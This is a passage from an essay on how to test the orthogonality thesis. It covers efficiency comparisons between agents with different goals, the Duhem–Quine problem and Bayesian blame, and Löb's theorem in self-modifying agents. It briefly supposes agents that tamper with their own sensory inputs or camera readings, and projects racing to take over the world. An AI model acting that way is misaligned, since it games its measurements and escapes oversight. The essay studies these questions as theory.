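A fair comparison would therefore give both agents the same written description of a paperclip and let neither ask for more. If the agent that wants paperclips still spent longer on the description than the one hired to make them, that would count against the thesis. But if the description didn't settle what counts as a paperclip for either agent, there would be more reason to blame the vagueness of the goal than the agent's motives.

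### How much inefficiency to allow

The size of *e* came up in an exchange on Arbital in December 2015. Readers could vote on a claim's probability, and Christiano (2015) was surprised to see votes of 99% for the orthogonality thesis. He first asked whether "arbitrarily powerful" agents included very stupid search programs with unlimited computing power. If so, the thesis would have little to do with real machines, which have limited resources. If the agents also had to be efficient, he thought 99% was "clearly crazy".

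Yudkowsky replied with his 95% standard. Arbital's *Technical and social approaches to AI safety* measures efficiency by comparing the resources a system uses with the fewest that any system needs for the same task. On this measure, a 95% efficient agent uses 1/0.95 times as many resources as its best rival, so *e* is about 0.053. A 50% efficient agent uses twice as many, so *e* is 1.

Christiano's standard, asymptotic equivalence, is stricter than this for very capable agents, whose efficiency has to approach 100%, but looser for simple ones. The planner argument would satisfy it. If an agent needs only 10 extra hours, for the loop, it is about 91% efficient on a job that takes a hired agent 100 hours, and 99.99% efficient on one that takes 100,000.

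Christiano objected to 99% confidence even on a 50% standard. Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't said 99% lightly, and wondered whether they were talking about the same thing. Christiano agreed that agents with unlimited computing power are probably orthogonal, and called this the only robust argument for the thesis. But the argument doesn't show that such agents are efficient, and he had some doubts even about the version of the thesis that ignores efficiency. He also thought agents with human values were much more likely than paperclip maximizers to be the exception.

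Christiano's three examples of how the thesis could fail would each affect the inequality differently and undermine the planner argument at a specific step.

In the first case, an agent that only wants influence has less need to suppress its unruly internal processes. If the aliens hire such an agent, these processes may cooperate only because making paperclips brings them influence. If so, the planner would work less well once an engineer removed that reward. Suppressing the processes would use resources for as long as the agent ran, which would add to *e*.

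In the second example, the agent runs on an algorithm that optimizes its own sensory inputs. The aliens can get paperclips from it by controlling those inputs and improving them each time it makes a paperclip. Without the aliens, the agent has no reason to make any. The engineer could build a small substitute for the aliens into the machine, as in Armstrong's company. Christiano thinks this might use up a constant fraction of resources, and that fraction would also add to *e*. He thought the first two examples might describe the same thing.

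In the third, even small components have to reflect the agent's goal, however complicated it is. On Arbital, Christiano considers a way round this, in which each component contains a short reference to the goal, such as "whatever is written in the envelope over there". But if the shortest usable reference is still longer than the simplest goal, agents with complicated goals will be slightly less efficient. This loss of efficiency would seem small, but it would come from holding the goal rather than from working out how to achieve it, so the strict thesis would be false.

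### A race between two projects

Yudkowsky asked whether a 5% gap would matter in practice, for instance to an AI with human values competing with others to take over the world. Christiano answered with a simple model in which two projects compete, one with a 5% disadvantage, and the more productive one wins. Productivity varies randomly, typically by a factor of two, so about two-thirds of projects would fall between half and twice the usual level.

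The calculation is easier with logarithms. Christiano assumed that productivity is log-normal, which means that its logarithm follows the familiar bell curve. For each project, the standard deviation of the natural logarithm is ln 2, or about 0.693. The difference between the two logarithms therefore has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.693, or about 0.980. Because of the 5% disadvantage, its average is ln 0.95, or about −0.051. The weaker project wins if the difference comes out above zero, so its chance is

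Φ(−0.051 / 0.980) ≈ Φ(−0.052) ≈ 0.479,

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. This is Christiano's figure of 48%, against 50% in an equal race.

If productivity is proportional to efficiency, the same formula gives the following chances for bigger gaps.

| Efficiency | *e* | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.053 | 48% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 46% |
| 50% | 1 | 24% |
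| 10% | 9 | 0.9% |

Christiano mentions several things that would change the result. Efficiency has more effect on who wins when luck plays a smaller role. If productivity typically varied by only 10%, the project with the 5% disadvantage would win about 35% of the time. Luck may also average out over a longer race. If there were 100 rounds, each with its own luck at the original level, and gains multiplied from one round to the next, the weaker project's chance would fall to about 30%.

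The disadvantage would also matter more with more competitors. In a race against nine equally good projects, the disadvantaged project would win about 8.9% of the time instead of 10%. This would reduce its chance of winning by about 11%, compared with about 4% in a race between two.

Christiano thought the overall loss from a 5% gap might be a few tenths of a percent, after taking his other views into account. He called it "regrettable but far from catastrophic", and hoped a little coordination would avoid it. In *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, which is about safe and unsafe systems rather than final goals, he similarly thought society could probably cope with a 10% gap in efficiency but not with a tenfold one. He estimated that a tenfold advantage in productivity would multiply a group's share of influence by 30 to 1,000 in a decade.

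So someone who cares about the thesis for practical reasons could reasonably set *e* at 0.05 or 0.1. Christiano had a different reason to prefer the stricter standard. He worried that careless reasoning could easily convince people that an approach to AI was a tenth as effective as its rival when the true figure was 0.0001%. In the inequality, they would take *e* to be 9 when it was 999,999. People who aim for asymptotic equivalence can't overlook such a mistake by treating every inefficiency as a detail.

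### Is the hired agent a fair standard?

The hired agent has a final goal too, which may be money or whatever it plans to spend the money on. So *S*(*U*) measures how hard *U* is to achieve for an agent that ultimately wants something else, rather than how hard *U* is in itself. If that other goal slows the agent down, *S*(*U*) will be too high, and the thesis will seem better supported than it is.

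A hired agent might be slow because it has to keep two things in mind, the paperclips and the money. Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals* argues that this slows the agent very little. One agent might lay rails for a cart of titanium, which it needs for a space probe, which it needs to find matter to turn into paperclips. Another might lay the same rails because it wants to hoard matter. Nearly all of the work is building probes and railways, which is the same for both agents. An agent that couldn't keep a long chain of purposes in order couldn't build a factory at all, so one more purpose at the end of the chain should make little difference.

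The same page considers the possibility that checking every plan against a distant goal takes 5% more computing time. If a hired agent needed this extra time, an agent that wanted paperclips could take 5% longer than the hired agent, and so pass the test with *e* at 0.05. But it would take about 10% longer than an agent that didn't need the extra time, because the two increases compound.

A bigger error is possible if all the hired agents have the same weakness. Suppose Christiano is right about sensory inputs, and agents that care about the outside world need 1,000 hours for a job that an agent that cared only about its inputs could do in 700. If researchers hire only agents that want money in the bank, they will measure *S*(*U*) as 1,000, and paperclip maximizers that also need 1,000 will pass the test. *S*(*U*) therefore has to be the smallest figure for any hired agent, whatever its final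 goal. Once the researchers hire an agent that cares only about its inputs, they will get the correct figure of 700, and the paperclip maximizers will fail.

This employee would rather tamper with its inputs than make paperclips, so somebody has to guard the inputs. Yudkowsky's aliens are extremely powerful and could presumably do this without burdening the agent, but ordinary employers can't. *Technical and social approaches to AI safety* compares unsafe AI to the familiar problem of getting an employee or contractor to act in your interests. You can get better service by giving that person a larger share of the gains, but then you keep less.

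Both sides should agree on whether to count the guards before they measure anything, because the choice can change the result. If the guards need 300 hours, the total for a hired agent is 700 hours without them and 1,000 with them, and only the first figure makes the paperclip maximizers look inefficient. The object-level rule suggests leaving the guards out, because guarding an employee's inputs is not part of working out how to make paperclips. But a machine that somebody could build might need the guards, so a defender could reasonably reply that nobody can get paperclips in 700 hours.

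Researchers can test whether a final goal is a handicap by giving several agents the same jobs and varying their motives. To test whether wanting money is a handicap, for example, they would compare an agent that wants money with one hired to earn it. One might object that this is circular, because the hired agent also has a final goal. But the thesis is about differences between final goals, so the comparison doesn't require an agent with no goal of its own.

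Suppose one agent wants paperclips and another wants stamps. Each agent does two jobs, making paperclips and making stamps, and receives the thing it wants as a reward for making the other. If both agents need 100 hours for each job, neither goal is a handicap. If the agent that wants paperclips needs 130 hours for each job and the other agent needs 100, wanting paperclips seems to make an agent worse at everything. If each agent needs 130 hours to make the thing it wants and 100 to make the other, the harm seems to come from pursuing a goal for its own sake.

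An agent that wanted paperclips might be better at making them than the hired agent. This would be consistent with the thesis, which requires only that such an agent be at least as good. But it would show that the hired agent had not found the cheapest way to make paperclips, and the researchers would have to ask whether another hired agent could do the job for less.

Two agents can compete at making paperclips, which are the same whoever makes them, but the comparison doesn't fit goals that are about the agent that has them. One of Armstrong's examples is wanting to prove the Gödel statement for the being you would be if you were more intelligent. A mathematical system's Gödel statement is one that the system can't prove if it is consistent. A hired agent that took on this goal would be trying to prove a statement about itself, not about you, so its success or failure wouldn't show how hard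 the goal was for you.

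## Auxiliary hypotheses and where the blame falls

Suppose an agent hired to make a million paperclips does so in 1,000 hours of computing time, but an agent built to want paperclips needs 1,300. Both sides had agreed beforehand to allow a loss of 5%, so the strong thesis looks false. But the researchers also assumed that the second agent really does want paperclips. If it doesn't, they have learned nothing about the thesis.

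The French physicist Pierre Duhem noticed this difficulty in physics, and the American philosopher W. V. Quine extended it to the whole of human knowledge. Scientists can rarely derive a prediction from a theory alone. They also need auxiliary hypotheses, which are further assumptions about such things as their instruments and the surroundings. Let *T* be the theory, *A* the auxiliary hypotheses and *O* the predicted observation. A failed test then supports this argument:

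1. If *T* and *A* are both true, *O* will happen.
2. *O* did not happen.
3. So *T* and *A* are not both true.

When a prediction fails, logic alone doesn't settle which of the hypotheses behind it is false. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem. Quine wrote that hypotheses face observation "as a corporate body", a phrase Gershman (2019) quotes in a paper on how people reason about auxiliary hypotheses.

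### What a test of the thesis assumes

Anyone who tests the strong thesis by comparing two agents relies on three auxiliary hypotheses:

- the goal assumption: the agent really has *U* as its final goal;
- the difficulty assumption: the researchers have estimated correctly how hard *U* is to achieve;
- the design assumption: a failure would not be peculiar to the agent's architecture, the general plan on which its builders made it.

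An episode in chemistry shows how the goal assumption could go wrong. In the nineteenth century, William Prout suggested that the atomic weight of every pure element is a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Chemists purified chlorine as well as they could and measured its atomic weight as 35.5. Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, points out that this contradicts Prout only if the purifying procedures leave a pure element. They didn't, because ordinary chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom with weights close to 35 and 37, which chemists then had no way to separate. An agent might similarly pass every check its builders know of and still have a mixture of goals. It might want both paperclips and a high reading on the camera that counts them, and spend 300 hours on the camera.

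The difficulty assumption is easier to defend, since a hired agent has already done the job in 1,000 hours. But the researchers may have given the two agents different jobs without realizing it. Perhaps the hired agent started with a list of wire suppliers, while the other agent had to compile one.

The design assumption is the most demanding, because the strong thesis requires only one good design for each goal. To blame the thesis for a failure, researchers have to assume that if any design could keep up with the hired agent, the one they tested would have.

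### Neptune and Vulcan

By the 1840s, astronomers knew Uranus was straying from the path they had calculated for it. Either Newton's theory of gravity was wrong, or they were wrong to assume they knew of every large body nearby. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England each blamed the assumption and worked out where an unknown planet would have to be. In September 1846, astronomers in Berlin looked where Le Verrier had told them to and found Neptune the same night, within a degree of his predicted position.

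Le Verrier tried the same approach with Mercury. The point where Mercury comes closest to the sun moves further round each century than Newton's theory implies, by about 43 seconds of arc, or roughly a hundredth of a degree. In 1859 Le Verrier suggested that unseen matter inside Mercury's orbit caused the excess. A country doctor reported seeing a planet there, and astronomers named it Vulcan, but nobody confirmed its existence. In 1915 Einstein explained the excess with a new theory of gravity.

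Before anyone looked for either planet, the case for Vulcan was much like the case for Neptune. Gershman gives Neptune as an example of how protecting a theory with new assumptions can lead to discoveries, though psychologists often treat this habit as a flaw in human reasoning.

In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1962), Popper objects to people who save a refuted theory by "introducing ad hoc some auxiliary assumption" (one made up for the occasion), or by reinterpreting the theory so that it escapes refutation. In passages collected in *Popper vs Conventionalism* (2017), he accepts that such an escape is always logically possible and concludes that scientists need a rule against it. On this view, whether a theory is falsifiable depends partly on how its defenders behave.

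Popper's rule allows a new auxiliary hypothesis if it makes the theory easier to refute. Le Verrier's hypothesis did, because it predicted a position that astronomers could check with their telescopes. The rule excludes the hypothesis, an example from Lakatos, that all bodies obey Newton's laws except for seventeen anomalous ones.

*Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* by Lakatos tells a story in which this rule is not enough. A physicist finds a small planet off course and suggests that an unseen planet is pulling it. Astronomers spend three years building a bigger telescope and find nothing. The physicist suggests that a cloud of dust hides the second planet. A satellite finds no dust, so he suggests that a magnetic field disturbed its instruments. Each suggestion is testable and fails, but he never gives up Newton's theory.

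Lakatos adds that defenders of a theory with a ceteris paribus clause can keep the theory whatever happens by replacing the clause. Defenders of the strong thesis could do this by changing what they mean by "tractable" after each failure.

Lakatos's remedy was to judge a series of theories instead of a single one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains, he thought scientists work in research programmes. Each programme has a hard core of central claims, which its supporters refuse to give up, and a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses, which they change when a prediction fails. A programme is progressive if each new version predicts something unexpected and some of these predictions come true. Otherwise it is degenerating. The Neptune hypothesis met both conditions, but the Vulcan hypothesis met only the first, because the planet it predicted wasn't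 there.

If the strong thesis is the hard core, then the goal, difficulty and design assumptions are its protective belt. Suppose a defender blames the design for the extra 300 hours in the paperclip test. She suggests that the agent wastes time because its memory is split between two machines, and predicts that it will need only 1,000 hours if its memory is on one. If the agent then needs only 1,000 hours, her explanation is supported, as the Neptune hypothesis was. If it still needs 1,300, her explanation fails, as the Vulcan hypothesis did. A defender who says only that some other design would do better has made no testable prediction.

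Lakatos didn't think astronomers should have abandoned Newton's theory because of Mercury's orbit, since they had no better theory until Einstein's. Astronomers who kept Copernicus's theory despite missing evidence also turned out to be right. If the earth goes round the sun, nearby stars should appear to shift slightly against distant ones over the year, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody detected this for nearly three centuries after Copernicus published his theory in 1543. But Lakatos allowed that a degenerating programme can recover, so his standard doesn't tell defenders of the thesis when to give up.

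### Dividing the blame

Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, uses Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, to work out how much a single failed prediction should lower confidence in a theory and in its auxiliary hypotheses.

His main example is the moon, which seemed to be speeding up slightly over the centuries. Laplace calculated that Newton's theory explained this, and astronomers celebrated. Adams later found a mistake in the calculation, and the theory no longer fitted the observations. This hardly troubled astronomers, who kept the theory and gave up the auxiliary hypothesis that nothing, such as friction from the tides, was noticeably changing the earth's rotation.

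Dorling argues that this was reasonable, even though it looks like dogmatism. He estimates that a typical astronomer would have given Newton's theory a probability of 0.9 and the auxiliary hypothesis 0.6. After the failure, the theory's probability falls only to 0.897, while the auxiliary's falls to about 0.003. Even an astronomer who started with 0.6 for the theory and 0.9 for the auxiliary should have ended with 0.56 and 0.07. The main reason is that most rival theories would not have predicted the effect either. Dorling puts the share that would have at only about 2%, weighted by how plausible they seemed.

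Strevens also addresses this problem, focusing on cases where a result matters only because it counts against the combination of a theory and its auxiliaries. We can treat a test of the strong thesis the same way. Let *T* be the strong thesis, with a probability of 0.9, and let *A* be the claim that the goal, difficulty and design assumptions are all true, with a probability of 0.6. Assume that *T* and *A* are probabilistically independent. If both are true, the agent that wants paperclips will fall behind only through bad luck, with a probability of 0.01. If either is false, the probability of falling behind is 0.5. These numbers are invented to illustrate how the blame divides between *T* and *A*.

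| Case | Probability before the test | Probability of failure | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| *T* and *A* both true | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.0054 |
| *T* true, *A* false | 0.36 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| *T* false, *A* true | 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| *T* and *A* both false | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.02 |

The products add up to 0.2354, which is the overall probability of failure. To find the new probability of the thesis, add the products for the two cases where it is true and divide by the total:

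(0.0054 + 0.18) / 0.2354 ≈ 0.79.

The same method gives the auxiliary assumptions a new probability of (0.0054 + 0.03) / 0.2354 ≈ 0.15. So a defender who responds to the failure by saying the test was probably flawed is not being evasive.

Now suppose the researchers had checked the assumptions first, and raised their joint probability to 0.95. The same failure would then reduce the thesis to

(0.855 × 0.01 + 0.045 × 0.5) / (0.855 × 0.01 + 0.145 × 0.5) ≈ 0.38.

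The probability of the assumptions would fall only to about 0.69. A second failure, with a different set of equally well-checked assumptions, would lower the probability of the thesis to about 0.04. The strong thesis is therefore refutable in practice if researchers can test the auxiliary assumptions separately and they hold up. A passed test would also support the thesis slightly more when the assumptions are more probable. It would raise the thesis from 0.9 to 0.95 if the assumptions had a probability of 0.95, and to 0.93 if they had a probability of 0.6.

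Researchers who check the assumptions after seeing the result of the comparison know which assumption they would like to be false, and may search it harder for faults. Checking before the comparison avoids this, although the order makes no difference in probability theory.

### Checking the assumptions first

Philosophers who reject Dorling's method also recommend testing auxiliaries separately. In *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, Mayo argues that Bayesian reconstructions don't help scientists decide which hypothesis to blame. She thinks scientists often solve such problems by testing the auxiliaries separately, with statistical methods that control the risk of error. *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010) argues similarly, in Popper's terms, that an auxiliary hypothesis can have its own record of surviving tests, which scientists can use to decide what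 to do.

Galileo's telescope is a simple case. Some of his critics suspected that the instrument was producing the mountains he saw on the moon. Lakatos notes that Galileo had almost no theory of optics to offer them. But anyone could point a telescope at a distant building, then walk over and check whether it looked the same up close.

Researchers could check the goal assumption by offering the agent money or a faked camera reading in exchange for paperclips and seeing whether it refuses. They could check the difficulty assumption by giving both agents the same information and having several hired agents do the job. They could check the design assumption by trying architectures with little in common, or by finding the cause of the failure and asking whether other designs would share it.

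A joint probability of 0.95 would be hard to reach. If the three assumptions are independent and equally probable, each needs a probability of about 0.983. One weak assumption can spoil the test. If the goal and difficulty assumptions each have a probability of 0.99 but the design assumption has 0.7, the joint probability is only 0.69, and a failure would leave the thesis with a probability of about 0.75. The design assumption may well usually be this weak, since nobody can try every design.

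Repeating a test helps only if the assumptions vary. If three tests failed, each relying on a separate set of assumptions with a joint probability of 0.6, the probability of the thesis would fall from 0.9 to about 0.39. One failure with assumptions whose joint probability is 0.95 would lower it slightly more. But if all three tests relied on the same assumptions, for instance because they used the same architecture and training method, the probability of the thesis would fall only to 0.78.

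Dorling's point about rival theories also applies here. Giving failure a probability of 0.5 if the thesis is false assumes that rival theories make failure fairly likely. If the rivals gave this particular failure a probability of only 0.02 when the auxiliary assumptions were true, the thesis would still have a probability of 0.88 after the failure, even if the assumptions had a probability of 0.95. Researchers should therefore choose goals that a serious rival implies will cause trouble. To test Christiano's suggestion about complicated goals, for example, they should use a complicated goal rather than paperclips.

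A near miss may even count in a theory's favour. Einstein and the Dutch physicist Wander de Haas tested the idea that magnetism comes from tiny circulating electric currents. In Dorling's account, their experiment found the effect they expected, except that its size was wrong by a factor of two. Physicists took this as strong support, because without the currents there was no reason to expect anything like it. Similarly, the strong thesis would fail a 5% test if the agent that wants paperclips fell behind by 6%. But if the thesis's serious rivals implied a loss of 30% or more, the result would count more heavily against them.

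Success can also be misleading. Dorling imagines a supposed psychic who guesses a thousand playing cards correctly, and says any impartial judge would suspect cheating. If an agent that supposedly wants paperclips matches the hired agent exactly in every trial, researchers should wonder whether it is working for some other reward of its own. If so, they have compared two hired agents, and a tie between them is no evidence for the thesis.

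Bayes's theorem doesn't determine how confident anyone should initially be in the thesis, and people disagree a great deal about that. The table shows how one failure would affect people with different initial confidence.

| Confidence before the test | After a failure, with assumptions at 0.6 | After a failure, with assumptions at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
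| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.06 |

Someone as confident as Yudkowsky, who gives the thesis a probability of 0.99, could reasonably remain confident after it failed one good test. But if it failed three good tests with separate assumptions, that probability should fall to about 0.03. People can therefore disagree about the thesis and still agree on how much a given failure should count against it.

Hartmann (2024) doubts that Lakatos would have been impressed by Dorling's solution. Dorling's calculation takes the theory as fixed, whereas Lakatos was interested in how people change a theory when it faces problems.

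### Three qualifications

Defenders of the strong thesis have questioned the tests and also qualified the thesis itself. Lakatos's early work on mathematics is a warning about where this can lead. Leonhard Euler conjectured that for any polyhedron (a solid with flat faces), the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out inside it has twice as many of each, which gives 4.

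When a solid such as the hollow cube violates Euler's formula, a mathematician can find the step in the proof that fails for it and make that step a condition of the theorem. This is better than replying that a hollow cube isn't a real polyhedron, which Lakatos called "monster-barring". Somebody who kept making that reply would end up claiming only that the formula holds for the solids for which it holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that excluding every solid with a hole would also discard some for which the formula is correct.

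So it is worth asking whether each qualification to the strong thesis was made for any reason besides removing a problem, and whether it led to any new prediction.

There is a good independent reason to exclude circular preferences. Economists have long required preferences to be noncircular when representing what someone wants by a single score, as John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern did in 1944, well before the debate over orthogonality. A specific step in the planner argument also requires the exclusion, because the planner needs a score to maximize and circular preferences have none. Without a score, nobody could say whether an agent with such preferences had done better or worse than a hired one. The exclusion leads to no new prediction about final goals, but it weakens the thesis very little.

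The exclusion of goals that dictate an agent's reasoning deserves more suspicion, because it removes what looks like a real counterexample. One such goal is to make paperclips for some final reason other than valuing them. An agent hired to make paperclips achieves this goal without trying, since its final reason is money. An agent with this as its final goal seems bound to have trouble, because it would be making paperclips for the sake of a goal about paperclips. The hired agent's success shows that the object-level search is easy, so a defender of the thesis can't blame the second agent's trouble on that search.

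Still, there is a reason for the exclusion. A courier company that promises to deliver any parcel to any address does not break its promise by failing to deliver a parcel marked "to be delivered by a different company". Any rival could easily deliver that parcel, but the company's failure would not be evidence of a problem with its vans. Similarly, the goal of making paperclips for some other final reason rules out the motive that the thesis is about.

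This reason doesn't justify excluding every goal that mentions reasoning. An agent could want to make paperclips without using long division, and a hired agent could accept the same restriction, so the comparison works as usual. A broad exclusion could also hide important failures. Suppose engineers tried to build an AI that helps people out of concern for them, and every version was slow. A defender could say that the thesis doesn't cover this goal because it dictates the agent's reasons. But Christiano thought human values were a much more likely exception to the thesis than paperclips. Defenders should therefore exclude a goal only if it forbids the agent from acting for the sake of that goal. Even this narrow exclusion adds no new prediction.

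Single architectures such as AIXI-tl are exempt because the thesis has been about possible agents, not all agents of a particular kind, since Bostrom's 2012 formulation. Anyone can also predict that AIXI-tl couldn't want diamonds from its definition, which refers only to sensory data.

Unlike the other two qualifications, this exemption commits defenders to a new claim. If AIXI-tl's limitation is peculiar to its architecture, some other design must be able to have diamonds as its goal and be at least as good at getting them as any hired agent. Defenders don't say how engineers could find such a design, and Christiano's suggestion about sensory inputs implies that none exists.

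Arbital warns critics of the thesis that they may have to backpedal as researchers invent more efficient algorithms. Defenders could have to backpedal too. Suppose engineers try ten more architectures, and every one that can have diamonds as a goal needs twice the computing power of the best hired agent. Defenders could exempt all ten for the same reason they exempt AIXI-tl. But unless they could explain what was wrong with each architecture and describe one without the fault, they would be doing what Lakatos's physicist did when he blamed first the dust and then the magnetic field.

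## Theorems that could count against the thesis

A defender of the strong thesis can hope that the next architecture will succeed at a goal, however many have failed. Engineers can't try every architecture, but a theorem can cover all designs of a given kind, including those nobody has thought of.

Theorems are relevant because the thesis is about which programs are possible, and a proof could settle that. On Arbital, Yudkowsky calls it "a statement about computer science", although he also wants it to be empirical. These are compatible if "empirical" means only that the thesis doesn't follow from his definitions of its terms. But whether a certain kind of program is possible doesn't depend on what anyone observes, though experiments with agents can suggest an answer.

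### Provable but not empty

A claim may have content even if mathematicians can settle it by proof. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, has many examples. In about 1960, the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured that no method of multiplying two *n*-digit numbers takes substantially fewer than *n*² steps, roughly the number the school method takes. Within about a week, a student, Anatoly Karatsuba, found a method that takes about *n*^1.585. For thousand-digit numbers, that is about 57,000 steps instead of a million, ignoring constant factors. Kolmogorov was wrong about the possible ways of multiplying, even though he knew what multiplication was.

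The strong thesis is like another kind of result, that one task is hardly any more difficult than another. Squaring a number looks easier than multiplying two different ones. But

*ab* = ((*a* + *b*)² − (*a* − *b*)²) / 4,

so anyone who can square quickly can also multiply quickly. For example, 7 × 5 is (144 − 4) / 4, or 35. The argument about reusing a hired agent's planner has the same form. It takes a machine that solves one problem and uses it to solve another with little extra work.

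Proofs about all possible methods depend on what counts as a method. For example, any method that sorts five numbered cards by comparing two at a time needs at least seven comparisons in the worst case, because the cards can be in 120 orders and six yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 2⁶, or 64. But if you drop each card into a slot marked with its number, you need no comparisons.

A theorem against the strong thesis would also cover only agents that fit its definitions, so a defender could reply by describing a design that doesn't fit them.

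### Agents with unlimited computing power

The simplest theoretical support for the thesis is a formula for an agent with no limit on its computing power:

π* = argmax over π of E[*U* | π].

The agent calculates the expected score of every policy π and follows the one with the highest score. To make it collect stamps instead of paperclips, you replace only *U*. Yudkowsky concludes that arguments about what all possible minds must want are wrong, because these agents are counterexamples.

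Armstrong used AIXI, a theoretical agent of this kind, in the same way. In a draft of his paper, he wrote that its methods work for any utility function, which made the thesis seem "trivially true" in the extreme theoretical case. A commenter on the draft objected that AIXI can maximize only a function of its sensory data. AIXI considers every computable account of where its data might come from. One account might describe the world in terms of atoms and another in terms of something else entirely, so nobody can tell AIXI in advance what to count as a paperclip. In the published version, Armstrong replaced "utility function" with "reward signal" and "seems trivially true" with "seems true".

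A formula that can take any goal still leaves out the limits on real agents. Checking every plan with 100 yes-or-no decisions, at a billion plans a second, would take 40 trillion years. The search would take equally long whether the goal was paperclips or stamps, but only because the agent uses no shortcuts. A hired agent that makes a million paperclips in 1,000 hours must be using shortcuts, and the strong thesis requires those shortcuts to work equally well for an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake.

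Armstrong tries to argue from unlimited agents to real ones with a thought experiment. An agent with unlimited computing power and goal *G* designs an AI to pursue *G* in our world. If it succeeds, that AI is possible, even though the designer isn't. But the designer would build whatever AI best served *G*, even if that AI wanted something else and pursued *G* for a reward. Armstrong therefore assumes an answer to the question the strong thesis is about.

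The agents in the simplest formulas also can't modify themselves, although they can build other machines. The formulas therefore don't rule out the possibility that self-examination undermines some goals.

### The Löbian obstacle

An agent that can change itself has to decide whether to trust the changed version. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that an agent's properties "tile" if the agent has no motive to change them. The properties then repeat from one version to the next.

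Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied tiling in 2013 in agents that act only on proof. Suppose a paperclip maximizer reasons in a formal system *T*, a fixed set of axioms and rules. It acts only if it can prove in *T* that the action is safe for paperclips. It would like to build a faster successor with the same axioms, the same rule and the same goal, but it runs into the following difficulty:

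1. The agent can't check the successor's actions one by one, because it can't foresee them all. If it could, it would hardly need a successor.
2. It therefore needs a general guarantee that whenever the successor proves an action safe, the action really is safe.
3. The successor also reasons in *T*, so the agent has to prove in *T* that proofs in *T* are reliable.
4. According to a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, *T* can prove "if *T* proves *P*, then *P*" only if *T* can already prove *P*.
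5. So the agent can get its guarantee for a particular action only if it can already prove that the action is safe. This is the case-by-case checking that it was trying to avoid.

The agent can't solve this problem by adding the guarantee to its axioms for every statement. Its axioms would then include "if I can prove that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", and by Löb's theorem it could prove that 0 = 1. From that it could prove anything, including that melting down every paperclip is safe.

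Löb's theorem is surprising, but its proof is short. Suppose that *T* proves "if *P* is provable, then *P*". We can construct a sentence *L* that is equivalent to "if *L* is provable, then *P*". If *L* is provable, then *T* proves both *L* and the fact that *L* is provable, so it proves *P*. By our supposition, *P* is then true. So if *L* is provable, then *P*. This is equivalent to *L*, and we can carry out the same reasoning within *T*, so *T* proves *L*. *T* then also proves that *L* is provable, so it proves *P*.

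*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes why delegating to another agent in general is harder than acting on one of its judgements. The first agent has to approve every judgement the second might make, rather than only the one it acts on. A machine could avoid part of the problem by not rewriting certain parts of its code. It could also give its successor weaker axioms, which it can prove reliable. But the successor would have to give its own successor even weaker axioms, so each generation could prove less than the last.

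The obstacle affects more than theorem-proving machines. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy rely on logics of knowledge or belief that, for the same reason, become inconsistent once agents can reason about themselves. The paper proposes two logics that avoid this inconsistency.

### Burdens that every goal shares

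The Löbian obstacle would be just as bad for an agent that wanted stamps or human happiness, because neither Löb's theorem nor any of the five steps above depends on what the agent wants. An agent hired for a long job also needs successors, and if it wants money, it has the same trouble trusting a successor that wants money.

A burden that all agents share, such as the time they spend on backups, doesn't count against the strong thesis. If doubts about successors doubled the time every agent needed for a job, a paperclip maximizer would still be as efficient as a hired agent. The thesis would be false if the doubts slowed down only the paperclip maximizer, because the slowdown would then depend on the agent's goal.

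The thesis survives only if the burden falls on every goal, because the hired agent may have any final goal. Suppose doubts about successors slow down every agent except those that want only today's wages. Somebody could then hire a new one of these each morning and make paperclips faster than any agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake. A single exempt goal could therefore refute the thesis for many other goals. The defender's best reply would be to put the daily workers inside one machine, as Armstrong suggested, and show that the whole machine has paperclips as its final goal.

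### Trust without proof

By early 2017, according to Arbital, researchers had described agents that could reason about themselves, keep their goals and cope with logical uncertainty. But their computing time grew roughly doubly exponentially with the length of the propositions they considered. If a proposition with *n* symbols took 2 to the power of 2ⁿ steps, one with ten symbols would take about 10³⁰⁸. Yudkowsky still saw this work as a challenge to anyone who thinks all AIs will end up valuing sapient life, because that person would have to claim that programmers could make such agents efficient only by giving them that goal.

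In *Seeking Collaborators* (2024), the AI safety researcher Abram Demski reported that nobody else from the earlier work on tiling was still pursuing it, as far as Demski knew. Demski had lost interest in agents that demand proof and preferred agents that maximize expected value. Armstrong had noticed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, so an agent that is only confident in its successor may avoid the obstacle the theorem poses for agents that demand proof.

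Demski and colleagues use updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An updateless agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit to before it knew its situation. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks you for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives you $100, but only if you would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a commitment to pay is worth $45 on average, so an updateless agent pays even though paying looks like a pure loss once the coin has landed heads.

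Their simplest theorem is about an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. A robot might consider rewiring itself so that it always answers the door, but it could instead leave its wiring alone and answer whenever somebody knocks. If nothing outside the robot depends on which option it chooses, it can expect the same number of paperclips either way, so it never strictly prefers to rewire itself.

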